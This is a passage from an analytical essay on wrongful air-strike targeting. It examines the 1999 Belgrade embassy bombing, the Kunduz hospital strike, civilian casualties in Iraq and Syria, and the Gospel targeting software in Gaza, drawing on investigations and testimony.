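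He got back on Friday afternoon and discovered that the strike was planned for that night. He could not reach the man he had spoken to on Tuesday, so he told a second officer in Naples about his concern and learned that the aircraft was already on its way. People later disagreed about what he said. The officers in Naples thought he meant that the building might not be the agency's headquarters but still belonged to the agency, in which case it would have remained a lawful target. The House committee interviewed both sides, and its chairman, Porter Goss, said that it looked so far like simple miscommunication. Nobody on either end of the line suspected that the building was an embassy.

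Myers's account starts earlier. According to FAIR, he found that the officer told a NIMA official eight days before the strike that he had heard the agency was about 1,000 yards south of the building, three times the distance Tenet gave. The NIMA official tried to arrange a meeting between the two CIA officers but failed. A few days later NIMA supplied six more images, which convinced the officer who had raised the doubt that he was right. If this is correct, people in two agencies knew of the doubt for more than a week.

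Hamre told the committee that officers well down the chain of command could stop a strike and had done so several times during the war. The headquarters had the authority to stop the strike on 7 May, but nobody there thought the caller was describing a serious problem. An officer needed a good reason to remove a building that had been listed without any requirement for good evidence of its location. The CIA's accountability board later asked why an agency officer, whose name the CIA has redacted, had not told a supervisor that day about a conversation on the possible mistake.

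### Why nobody had recorded the move

American officials had visited the embassy's new building several times, and some CIA employees knew where it was. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1999) pointed out that hundreds of diplomats from NATO countries had gone there each October for China's national day. A 1997 CIA report on another subject included the correct address, but nobody copied it into a database. An official at the May briefing answered "Anybody" when a reporter asked who was responsible for reporting such a change.

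Consulting the agency's regional experts might not have been enough. In the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999), the Balkan Task Force wrote that its analysts had followed the online discussion of this target without taking part, because they knew nothing that would have let them correct the mistake. Help would have had to come from people who had been to the street.

Tenet told the committee that the databases were in poor condition because agencies routinely gave their upkeep a low priority and often cut it first when money or staff ran short. Analysts saw the work as thankless and invisible, and senior managers paid attention to it only occasionally, usually after something had gone wrong. Tenet said the agencies had for too long moved people from basic records to support for current operations, and he did not think a shortage of money was the main problem. An official at the May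 briefing put more weight on money, saying that the databases would have been more up to date with more people, but that this was no excuse.

Tenet also said that the databases were "constructed to catalog targets not non-targets". Foreign embassies got little attention because nobody intended to bomb them. He said American embassies were an exception because planners had to know where they were in case of an evacuation. The agencies therefore kept good records of places their staff needed for other purposes, but the check for protected sites relied on records that almost no one needed until the day of the check. Sixteen years later, the Joint Chiefs still had staff start the no-strike list from the target database.

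The committee heard conflicting accounts of how high a priority Yugoslavia had been for the agencies. Nancy Pelosi, then a member, said that one agency had blamed the faulty database on Yugoslavia being in the lowest tier of intelligence priorities. Tenet replied that he disagreed vehemently, since the Balkans had been in the top tier for years. Later in the hearing he conceded that maintaining the database might have had a lower priority than other work on the region. That seems the likeliest explanation, and it implies that agencies can devote a task force, satellites and spies to a country without keeping their list of its buildings up to date.

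*NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth 2001), a RAND study for the US Air Force, reports that some critics instead blamed the 1996 decision to merge the CIA's photographic interpretation centre into NIMA, after which many experienced analysts quit in protest. Tenet and Hamre defended NIMA. They said that its map was out of date, as any city map is soon after printing, but that an officer had used it for a purpose it was never meant for.

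After the bombing, the Defense Intelligence Agency and NIMA set up a rapid procedure for urgent corrections to the databases. US agencies would report whenever a foreign embassy moved or a new one opened, and in future wars the United States would ask other governments where their buildings were. The Joint Staff would examine every target nominated in Washington. Hamre expected target folders to state how the analyst had found the location and how confident the analyst was. Tenet wanted the CIA's station chief, the defence attaché and others who knew a city to sign off on targets there.

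At least one of these ideas was not new. Lambeth reports that planners in the 1991 Gulf War had contacted foreign governments whenever they were unsure where an embassy was, and had marked protected buildings in Baghdad with red circles. By 1999, either the practice had lapsed or nobody thought to use it for a target they believed was an arms agency. Hamre also warned that nobody could find an eyewitness for every strike in a big war, and said that US forces had processed 2,000 strikes a night in 1991. He and Tenet agreed that people with local knowledge should at least help to compile the no-strike list.

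The new reporting duty covered embassies. A capital has at most a few hundred of them, and their governments will readily say where they are. A country has far more schools and clinics, which open and move without diplomatic notice. In 2026, the targeting records did not include the change of use of a school in Minab.

### The goal of 2,000 targets

Planners had expected the war to last two or three days, with about 50 targets. Yugoslavia did not give in, and by Lambeth's account General Wesley Clark, the American commander of NATO's forces, had only 100 approved targets at the end of the first week. He obtained general permission to attack certain classes of target, such as air defences, and pressed his staff for 5,000 candidates. They persuaded him that Serbia did not have that many, so he asked for 2,000. Some planners mocked the new goal as "T2K". Clark defended it in his memoirs as "a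 large round number", big enough to end the daily argument over how many targets NATO's governments would approve.

This was a quota, and a high one, since NATO struck just over 900 targets in the whole war. It may have been less extreme than it sounds, because Lambeth does not make clear whether Clark was counting targets or aimpoints, and one target can have several aimpoints. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA 'Nominated' Target NATO Mistakenly Hit* quotes NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, as saying that NATO had already struck 1,900 aimpoints.

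Lambeth finds that the goal lowered the quality of the list. Planners began to propose targets unrelated to Yugoslavia's military strength, and they sometimes chose an aimpoint mainly because no homes stood near it. A few officers he cites said they were bombing targets simply because someone had approved them. The arms agency does not fit this pattern, because nobody at the hearing disputed that it was a proper military target, and it would have belonged on a much shorter list. If the quota contributed to the embassy bombing, it must have done so in some other way.

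Lambeth writes that the error arose "in considerable part" from Clark's pressure for 2,000 targets, which led the CIA's Counter-Proliferation Division to nominate one. This small office worked on the spread of missiles and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and had no particular knowledge of targeting or of Yugoslavia. The claim is plausible, but it has no footnote in a book that is otherwise heavily footnoted, and Lambeth does not say who determined it. The Air Force paid for the study, and the Air Force's senior general in the campaign, Michael Short, had quarrelled with Clark throughout the war over what to bomb. That is no reason to dismiss the claim, but a source would make it easier to trust.

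The testimony supports a weaker version of this claim. Two members of the committee asked whether there had been a push for more targets, and Hamre said yes both times. Tenet said that the military command had made it known in March that it was looking for targets, and that CIA staff had then begun working with the command to find some. Neither man mentioned a number. Myers, however, found that the division had acted on its own initiative, apparently without a request from NATO or the Pentagon. Both accounts could be true if the command made a general appeal and the division responded with an idea of its own.

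The dates also fit poorly with Lambeth's explanation. The CIA was already considering the arms agency in March. The bombing began on 24 March, and Lambeth says Clark set his goals only after the first week, so the idea for this target probably came before the figure of 2,000. The goal could still have made people in April more willing to approve the package without close review. But about three weeks passed between the work on the maps and the strike, and an official at the May briefing said that the target had been under evaluation "for a considerable period of time". That was ample time to ask how the officer had found the address.

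Demand for more targets almost certainly helped to draw the CIA into work that it did not know how to do. It is unproven whether the number 2,000 played any part in this nomination. The pace of the air war is an even weaker explanation. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1999) blamed that spring's run of mistaken strikes on the quickening pace, with more than 600 flights on many days, but more flights do not explain an error that an officer made at a desk in April.

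### China's rejection and the reports of a deliberate attack

China never accepted the American account. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) describes five bombs striking from different angles and names the dead as the journalists Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying. Within days of the bombing, Beijing demanded an apology with an official explanation, a full investigation with prompt publication of the results, and severe punishment for those responsible. It also broke off talks with Washington on military contacts, weapons proliferation and human rights. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in several Chinese cities.

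In June 1999 Thomas Pickering, an under-secretary of state, went to Beijing and gave much the same explanation that Tenet gave Congress a month later, but China rejected it. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, which China said was not enough. The two governments agreed on compensation, as Dumbaugh records. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and agreed to seek another $28 million from Congress for the building. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage done by the crowds.

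In October 1999 the Observer in London and Politiken in Copenhagen reported that the United States had bombed the embassy on purpose. Their sources were unnamed NATO officers, most of them European, who said that the embassy had been transmitting radio signals for the Yugoslav army. If the reports are true, the bombing was not a targeting error, and the explanation about out-of-date databases was a cover story.

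Some of the circumstances do look suspicious. In *Two Victims in U.S. Raid Reportedly Were Spies*, Schmitt (1999) cited American officials and a Western diplomat who said that the bombs had destroyed the embassy's intelligence centre and that two of the three dead were intelligence officers. The only target that the CIA nominated during the war turned out to be the embassy of China, which had opposed the war. FAIR adds that the Counter-Proliferation Division was part of the CIA's covert operations side, and that the agency's counter-proliferation analysts had singled out China in 1997 as a leading supplier of technology for weapons of mass destruction. Even Andrew Rosenthal, the foreign editor of the New York Times, called the official explanation "bizarre".

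Myers, however, interviewed more than 30 officials in Washington and Europe and found no evidence that the attack was deliberate. The House committee's staff had reviewed the original targeting documents and conducted their own interviews, and Goss and the committee's senior Democrat both treated the bombing as a mistake. Lambeth doubts that Washington could have kept such a plot secret. He also quotes the scholars Ivo Daalder and Michael O'Hanlon, who argued that the foreseeable damage to relations with China and to NATO's unity far outweighed anything the United States could gain by silencing a transmitter.

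The defence analyst William Arkin also concluded that the bombing was an accident. He said in Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000) that someone at the CIA had simply misread a map. FAIR objected that he had interviewed only American officers, although the accusation came from Europeans. That criticism is fair, but it applies less to Myers, who also worked in Brussels, Paris and Italy. The Times would not say how many of the NATO officers he interviewed were European. The sources for the Observer and Politiken said that they would lose their jobs if named. This is believable, but their anonymity means that outsiders can't test what they said. Rosenthal called the Observer's article "not terribly well-sourced", according to In These Times.

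On the published evidence, an accident is much the better explanation. For the strike to have been deliberate, either the doubting officer, the reviewers and the committee's witnesses all took part in the deception, or the plotters hid their purpose from all of them and were lucky that nobody checked the address. An accident required only that several busy people each assumed someone else had checked it, which is what Tenet said had happened. The arms agency survived the war undamaged, and FAIR finds it odd that NATO never went back for such a valuable target. But after 7 May few commanders would have wanted to order another strike 300 metres from the ruins of the Chinese embassy.

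## Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, 2014 to 2019: strikes that went around the review

On 3 October 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a trauma centre that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran in Kunduz, a city in northern Afghanistan. Unlike the embassy in Belgrade, which the databases had in the wrong place, the hospital was correctly located on the US no-strike list. MSF had given the correct coordinates to several US officials, and staff had entered them properly, but the information never reached the people who were firing.

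### The hospital in Kunduz

Three generals from outside Afghanistan investigated the attack. Their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses and compiled over 3,000 pages of documents, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. The military later turned the case into a training exercise, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, which sets out the sequence of events more plainly.

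The Taliban had captured the city, and Afghan troops were trying to retake it with help from a small US special forces team. The team had been fighting for four days with very little sleep. The Afghans' next objective was a compound belonging to their own intelligence service, which they believed the Taliban were using as a command post. They asked the Americans for air support. The aircraft was an AC-130U, a converted transport plane that circles a target and fires guns from its side.

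The aircraft took off an hour early, and its crew had little more than a radio frequency, a call sign and approximate coordinates. This was not unusual, because crews expected to receive the rest electronically on the way. PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital* reports that the crew had not loaded the no-strike data before the hurried departure. The satellite link then failed, so data that someone emailed to the aircraft did not arrive.

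The crew over Kunduz believed that someone had fired a missile at them, and moved their orbit several miles out. From that distance and angle, the sensors matched the target's coordinates to an open field, so the crew asked for a physical description. The American controller directing the aircraft could not see the compound, which was about 400 metres from his position, and his video receiver was not working. He passed on what the Afghan troops told him. According to the Defense Department, the description could have fitted many buildings in the city. The crew matched it to the hospital, about 400 metres from the intended target.

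The crew had the longest time to notice the mistake. They watched the hospital for over an hour and saw several people walking about, none of whom appeared armed. They asked the controller more than once to confirm the target and what to do about the people there. He replied "affirmative", and told them to strike a T-shaped building and anyone who ran from it. The crew and the controller each assumed they were talking about the same building.

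The crew also had a second chance to rely on the coordinates. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said at a press conference that November that the targeting system pointed to the correct compound once the aircraft returned to its original orbit. The crew still stayed with the building that fitted the description.

Their headquarters at Bagram air base could have stopped the attack too. A minute before opening fire, Campbell said, the crew sent Bagram the coordinates of the building they were about to hit. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not realise the coordinates matched an entry on it. The Joint Chiefs require this check before every strike, including one at short notice, and one person with both the coordinates and the list could have done it in a few moments.

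The aircraft opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. At 2:19, MSF staff began telling US officials that the hospital was under attack. The message went through several levels of command, where officers first had to work out who was shooting. The special forces commander on the ground knew of no hospital in Kunduz and thought the aircraft was hitting the Taliban. He stopped the attack at about 2:38, about 19 minutes after the first warning.

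The investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 injured. Doctors Without Borders later put the deaths at 42, including 14 of its staff. US commanders disciplined 16 people with measures such as reprimands, retraining and removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges. Campbell concluded that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Central Command did not call this a war crime, saying the term was typically reserved for intentional acts. Doctors Without Borders replied that armed groups cannot escape responsibility simply by ruling out intent.

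The military also pointed out that the hospital had no recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night. A lit red cross on the roof might well have saved the hospital, but MSF had supplied the coordinates so that its patients' safety would not depend on what a gunship crew could see in the dark.

Kunduz is one of the clearest cases of missing review in the public record. The hospital's record was current, and no investigator reported a quota. Haste contributed, through the early take-off and the exhaustion of the ground team. Unclear responsibility also contributed. The Defense Department's trainers ask their students who should make sure that everyone knows the no-strike list, but they give no answer.

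### Counting from the ground in northern Iraq

Outsiders could eventually reach places that a US-led coalition had bombed in its air war against Islamic State (ISIS), the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014. Their access allows a rougher but broader test of how often errors happen, which an inquiry into one attack cannot establish.

For *The Uncounted*, the journalists Khan and Gopal (2017) visited nearly 150 bombing sites in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017. To calculate how often air strikes killed civilians, they chose three places of different sizes: the centres of the towns of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. There they tried to visit the site of every air strike from the period of ISIS control, 103 in all. They left out damage from ground fighting, interviewed residents and officials, studied satellite images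 and looked for traces of militants, such as bunkers and graffiti.

One in five of the strikes in the survey had killed civilians. Democracy Now! (2017) reported that the coalition's data showed civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the survey's best-known result, that strikes killed civilians 31 times as often as the official data showed.

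With a sample of only 103 strikes, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere between about 12 and 28 per cent, though even 12 per cent would be almost 20 times the coalition's figure. A more serious problem is that the official rate covered the whole of Iraq, including strikes on fighters in open country, while the survey covered three populated places. The coalition could also log several bombs in one area as a single strike. But the survey may have understated the harm, because it left out western Mosul, where civilian deaths may have been worst, and everything after December 2016, when a rule change let more commanders on the ground call in strikes. The survey therefore doesn't justify multiplying the national total by 31, but it is strong evidence that the coalition was missing most of the civilian deaths it caused in towns.

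Khan and Gopal could find no ISIS target near about half of the deadly strikes. This suggests that roughly one strike in ten in the sample was wrongful targeting in the strict sense, and that the other deadly strikes killed people who were near a real target. The split is approximate because a few men who had spent one night in a house might leave no trace for reporters to find a year later.

Some of these errors came from old intelligence. In Qaiyara a strike destroyed the house of Salam al-Odeh and killed him, his wife and three of their four children. An Iraqi official who was a coalition informant told the journalists that he had spotted an ISIS mortar under trees nearby and sent in the coordinates. The militants had moved it by the time the coalition acted. Neighbours offered another possible reason, that ISIS had occupied a house in the area a year earlier and then left. Either way,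 the information had once been true. A report on a mortar can go out of date in an afternoon, so reviewing records every few years would not prevent errors with targets like this.

The coalition also admitted that it had mistaken a family's home in Mosul for an "ISIS headquarters" in September 2015, killing four people. Airwars (2017), a group that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, reported that the coalition had still not commented publicly on the survey's wider findings three weeks after it appeared. In the same period, the coalition claimed to have killed tens of thousands of ISIS fighters in Iraq and 466 civilians (Common Dreams, 2017).

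### The Pentagon's own files

Khan then spent several years using freedom of information requests and lawsuits to obtain the military's internal assessments of civilian deaths. The New York Times published the results in December 2021. The 1,311 assessments covered reports of civilian casualties from September 2014 to January 2018. Military staff had judged 216 of the reports, about one in six, to be "credible", meaning that US or allied forces had more likely than not caused the harm.

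In its own files, the military listed misidentification as a cause in only 4 per cent of the cases it accepted. At the sites that the Times visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured. These sites were not a random sample, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, one would expect the military's figure to be lower, given how it investigated. Investigators went to the site of the strike in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. Mostly they looked again at aerial footage, some of which had misled the people who ordered the strike.

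The footage was often brief and could not show who was indoors. Analysts recorded no civilians at houses where families were sleeping through the day during Ramadan, sheltering from the heat or crowding together for safety. In Mosul in early 2017, an aircraft hit a dark car at a junction because the people watching took it for a car bomb. Inside were a man, his wife and their two children, who were fleeing the fighting. In July 2016, near the Syrian village of Tokhar, US special operations forces bombed what they believed were three ISIS staging areas and reported 85 fighters dead. According to the Times, they had hit houses where farming families were taking refuge and killed more than 120 people.

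The newspaper concluded that the air war had suffered from "deeply flawed intelligence, rushed and imprecise targeting", as quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Captain Bill Urban, the spokesman for Central Command, replied that even with the best technology, mistakes happen because information is incomplete or misread, and that the military tries to learn from them. His explanation of the mistakes is fair, but the files make his claim about learning harder to accept, because reviewers rarely found misidentification and so had little to learn from.

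Many of these strikes had been reviewed, in that staff had watched the target and someone with authority had approved the attack. Such a review can fail even when nobody evades it, because the reviewer may see only the same few minutes of video as the person proposing the strike. The check in 1999 had a similar flaw, since it compared a mistaken location with a copy of itself.

### Raqqa: a procedure that the military followed

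The battle for Raqqa, the Syrian city that ISIS treated as its capital, lasted from June to October 2017. Kurdish-led Syrian forces fought on the ground, while the coalition supported them with aircraft and artillery. The Pentagon later asked RAND to study the harm to civilians, and RAND published its findings in March 2022.

RAND's most likely estimate was that the coalition had killed 774 civilians in Raqqa, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). The coalition acknowledged killing 178. Lolita Baldor reported for the Associated Press that other estimates exceed 1,600. Local forces said they had recovered 4,000 civilian bodies from the rubble, but nobody has established how those people died, and ISIS was deliberately attacking residents throughout the battle.

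The researchers conducted more than 80 interviews and found that most of the strikes were at short notice. This limits how much a target database could have caused or prevented errors. When an allied unit came under fire from a building, staff relied on drone video and what the unit told them, not on a record that analysts had prepared over several months.

Even when there was more time, civilians went unnoticed. *Civilian Casualties*, an article about the study, reposted by the Syrian activist group Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, describes an attack shortly before the battle. US aircraft bombed a former school where the coalition believed ISIS was hiding weapons and fighters. Families had taken refuge there. Officials looked at surveillance images, saw no clear sign of civilians in the rubble and dismissed the reports of deaths. Human Rights Watch visited the site, interviewed survivors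 and listed 40 of the dead by name. If fighters were in the school, the target was genuine and the error was failing to notice the civilians inside.

RAND saw officials dismiss reports in this way dozens of times. The military's stated standard was to investigate if it had more likely than not killed a civilian, but in practice officials wanted a "smoking gun". Uncounted deaths also affected later strikes, because planners who believed that strikes on crowded buildings had killed hardly anyone had no reason to ask for longer surveillance before the next strike.

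RAND did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war, and it found that the Defense Department had followed its own policies and procedures. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) lists conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence as the main causes of civilian harm. Raqqa is therefore a poor example of officers evading the rules, because most of the strikes there were at short notice and the rules for such strikes required less checking.

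Commanders argued at the time that heavy civilian losses were inevitable against an enemy dug in among residents it would not let leave. Airwars' *Credibility Gap* (2018) records and disputes that defence. In 2017 Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition, rejected the reports of severe harm, as PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) describes. The commanders' argument is partly right, and RAND accepts much of it, but RAND also found that some of the harm followed from the coalition's choices. The coalition encircled the city, which left fewer ways out, and relied on air power to keep its own troops few and relatively safe. The Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn’t do enough to lessen civilian casualties* quotes RAND's description of a "considerable risk trade-off". With few soldiers near the fighting, the coalition also had few people who could say what was in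 a building.

John Kirby, the Pentagon's press secretary, responded that "No other military works as hard as we do to mitigate civilian harm". That may be true even if the count was too low by a factor of four.

### Talon Anvil and the use of self-defence

Talon Anvil, a secret US cell that directed strikes against ISIS for a special operations task force, reportedly bypassed the review routinely. The New York Times revealed its methods in December 2021, relying largely on former military and intelligence staff who had worked with it. Most of them spoke anonymously about classified work, so outsiders cannot check much of what follows.

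The cell worked around the clock in three shifts, in plain offices in Iraq and Syria, according to The Week's summary of the report, *NYT*. Its staff sorted through drone footage and tips from Syrian and Kurdish allies. The most senior enlisted member on duty from Delta Force, the army's secret commando unit, had the power to order a strike. This was often a sergeant. About 20 people ran the cell, according to The New Arab's *Secret US military unit 'killed civilians' in anti-IS operations in Syria, Iraq*.

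Before an ordinary offensive strike, a drone watched the target, sometimes for days, and the proposal was reviewed by analysts, a military lawyer and commanders at the air headquarters in Qatar, who could refuse permission. In a fast battle, the whole process might take only minutes.

In self-defence, soldiers in immediate danger could call in an aircraft without waiting for most of the people who normally reviewed a strike, and they could do the same to protect allied forces. This exception is necessary because a squad that sees a truck bomb coming down the road has perhaps a minute to act, and people would die if it had to wait for an analyst.

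Former members of the task force told the Times that Talon Anvil stretched this exception to cover nearly everything. They said the cell called strikes self-defence even when the target was miles from any fighting, reasoning that an ISIS fighter anywhere might later threaten an ally. An Air Force officer who had reviewed the strikes told the newspaper that by late 2018 the task force as a whole was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of them. The military has not published records that would confirm or correct this estimate.

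The 80 per cent share does not prove abuse, because the task force's Syrian partners were attacking ISIS positions almost daily and many of their calls for help must have been real. But American soldiers in Syria mostly advised from well behind the front line, so few of these strikes can have protected Americans under fire. The share therefore depends heavily on how loosely the cell defined a threat to its allies, and the former members' testimony is the best available evidence of that.

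Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser who co-wrote a 2018 Defense Department report on civilian harm, told the Times that the cell's rate of civilian casualties was ten times that of operations he had tracked in Afghanistan. Common Dreams (2021) repeats the comparison and quotes a former Air Force intelligence officer, who called the cell's members "ruthlessly efficient" and said that they "also made a lot of bad strikes". The self-defence claims cannot explain the whole tenfold difference, because civilians were harder to avoid in Syria's besieged towns than in most of rural Afghanistan. Lewis was also struck that the rate rose year after year, which is more troubling, though the fighting was moving into more densely populated areas at the same time.

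The Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US Army's academy, West Point, published *U.S. Strike Cells* in reply to this reporting. The paper calls the reporting provocative and contrasts American conduct with Russia's deliberate attacks on hospitals, schools and markets in Syria. The difference in intent is real, but it has no bearing on whether a sergeant in Talon Anvil used the self-defence rule to avoid a lawyer.

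None of the published accounts mentions a quota. The former members describe people who wanted to move fast and saw outside reviewers as a delay. The coalition did announce large totals of dead fighters, but no order, form or witness has emerged to show that anyone set a number in advance, for Talon Anvil or in Kunduz or Raqqa. These cases are good evidence of skipped and shortened review and of a high tempo, but hardly evidence of quotas.

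### The strike at Baghuz

The task force's most disputed strike took place on 18 March 2019 at Baghuz, where the last ISIS fighters in Syria were holding out among a large number of women and children. Allied Syrian forces reported a counter-attack and asked for help. The task force looked for civilians through a drone with a standard-definition camera, saw none and called in an F-15E jet, classing the strike as self-defence. Staff at the air headquarters in Qatar had a sharper picture from another drone and, the Times reported, watched the bombs fall on a crowd of mostly women and children. The task force did not know the better drone was there, so, as in Kunduz, the people who decided to fire lacked crucial information that others on the American side had.

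An Air Force lawyer in Qatar reported the strike at the time as a possible war crime, but the report led to little action for more than two years. When the Times asked about the strike in 2021, Central Command said it had killed 80 people, including 16 fighters and four civilians. It could not say whether the other 60 were fighters or civilians, partly because women and children in the enclave had sometimes carried weapons.

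After the newspaper's report, the defence secretary ordered a new review under Army General Michael Garrett, and the Pentagon released a summary in May 2022. Garrett found that the strike had killed 52 enemy fighters, one of them a child, and four civilians, and had wounded 15 more civilians. He concluded that the ground commander had not broken the law of war or the rules of engagement, and had tried to make sure no civilians were present, though some of the commander's information was wrong. Garrett criticised the military for reporting and investigating the deaths late and incompletely, but did not recommend disciplining anyone for the strike.

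The review supports the military's important claim that a real attack on its allies prompted the call. It is weaker evidence of who died. Garrett counted every man killed as a fighter, and outsiders cannot judge how he distinguished fighters from civilians because most of the underlying evidence remains classified. The finding that one self-defence claim was reasonable also provides little information about the thousands of other strikes in the campaign.

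Congress, in its defence law for 2020, required a broader study of how the Pentagon assesses, investigates and responds to civilian harm everywhere it fights. RAND, which carried out the study, credited senior leaders with a strong commitment to the law but found that the department lacked the organisation, training and equipment to meet its existing responsibilities. The department had too few people assigned to study civilian harm, and the officers who did the work often rotated out before they had learned it. In 2022 the Pentagon began to hire permanent staff for this work.

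## Gaza from 2023: target banks, the Gospel and Lavender

In Raqqa, troops on the ground requested most of the strikes as they fought. The Israeli air force has often bombed the Gaza Strip with few or no soldiers inside it, so it needed its own list of targets, and in several wars it used up that list. *Israel’s Targeting AI*, published by the London defence research institute RUSI, describes how the air force would hit every target it knew about within a few weeks. Intelligence officers quoted in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, said this had happened after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021.

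On 7 October 2023 fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist group that governs Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel, mostly civilians, and took around 240 captive. The air campaign that followed was far more intense than the earlier ones, but this time the target list did not run out. Two software systems reportedly helped keep it full: the Gospel, which proposed buildings and other sites, and Lavender, which scored residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

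Most of what outsiders know about how soldiers used these systems comes from current and former officers who spoke anonymously, because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. The army has published its rules and denied much of the testimony, but it has not let outsiders examine either system.

### The target bank

Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had long kept a target bank for Hamas and for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Each entry gave a precise location, down to a particular tunnel or floor of an apartment building. Analysts had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve each target before it entered the bank. These details come from a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald and based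 on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Continuous updating is a good defence against outdated records, but it takes a lot of work.

In 2019 Israel announced a targeting directorate to build up its target bank before the next war. Aviv Kochavi, who had recently retired as the army's chief of staff, boasted of the results in a June 2023 interview quoted by The Jewish Press (2024) and +972 Magazine. He said the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the new machine produced 100 a day in the 11-day war of 2021.

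Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase, but the two figures are hardly comparable. The lower one describes a slow year in peacetime, while the higher one describes a war, when large amounts of intelligence arrive and a directorate of several hundred people is working on it. The older methods must also have produced far more than 50 targets a year at times, because the army struck more than 5,000 in 2014, which would have taken a century to prepare at that rate.

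A commander from Unit 8200 later said in a talk at Tel Aviv University that data science had helped the army hit 450 targets in the 2021 war. If the army's total of about 1,500 targets was counted the same way, data science contributed to roughly 30 per cent of them.

The number of targets struck is a better guide to how much changed in 2023. The daily rates below follow from totals in +972 Magazine, which took the 2023 figure from the army's spokesperson:

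| War in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, up to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The rate was two to four times that of the earlier wars. By mid-December the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

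The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the army had gone through much of its pre-war database of vetted targets within days. The Washington Post likewise found that the bank ran low and that the army used the Gospel to refill it. This changed the kind of mistake to expect. A target from the old bank might have gone out of date since an analyst last looked at it, while one the software had just proposed could rest on recent information but had not been through years of checking.

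### How the Gospel proposed buildings

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) searches a store of intelligence that soldiers call "the pool", which includes intercepted communications, satellite images and material from social networks. It runs on hundreds of algorithms, many built for one narrow purpose. Engineers trained one to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. A former officer told the Post that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst then examined each suggestion, and a senior officer added those that passed this review to the target bank.

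The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) give much the same outline in an explanation last updated in October 2026. The software combines data from separate sources and suggests objects for an analyst to review. The analyst examines the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised officer must approve the target.

A buried rocket launcher is a fairly easy case for automation, because the analyst can look at the photograph and judge whether the software is right. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the Gospel also recommended the private homes of suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Homes are harder because a satellite image can't confirm that a suspected member lives there, so the entry for the house is only as reliable as the entry for the man.

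Senior commanders could not easily tell how much to trust a finding, because the reports they received did not state whether it came from a person or an algorithm. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the Washington Post. John Hamre had a similar concern after the Belgrade bombing, when he wanted every target folder to explain how the analyst had found the location. An internal audit found that some Israeli programs for processing Arabic misinterpreted slang, and one system could not distinguish Hamas members' use of "watermelon" as code for a bomb from references to the fruit.

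Nobody has published an error rate for the Gospel. Amnesty International investigated one attack that may have been based on an incorrect record, the bombing of a crowded market street in the Jabaliya refugee camp on 9 October 2023. The Israeli army said it had aimed at a mosque with Hamas operatives inside, but satellite images show no mosque nearby. It is unclear whether the software helped choose the target, or whether the army only described the target inaccurately afterwards.

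The army classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days of the war as "power targets", which include residential towers, banks and government offices. One source who had served in earlier offensives told +972 Magazine that the instructions were to look for towers where half a floor could be linked to Hamas. Several sources who had worked on such targets understood the real purpose to be shocking the population into putting pressure on Hamas. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said every attack had a legitimate military target. If Hamas did have an office in a tower, the target record was accurate and the strike was not wrongful targeting, whether or not it was lawful.

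### Pressure for more targets

Several officers described pressure to produce many targets. "We work quickly and there is no time to delve deep into the target," said one who had served in the targeting directorate. The officer added that staff believed their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. Another told the Guardian that superiors shouted at staff to "bring us more targets", as quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. An intelligence officer told the Post that he had seen the army use AI to cut corners.

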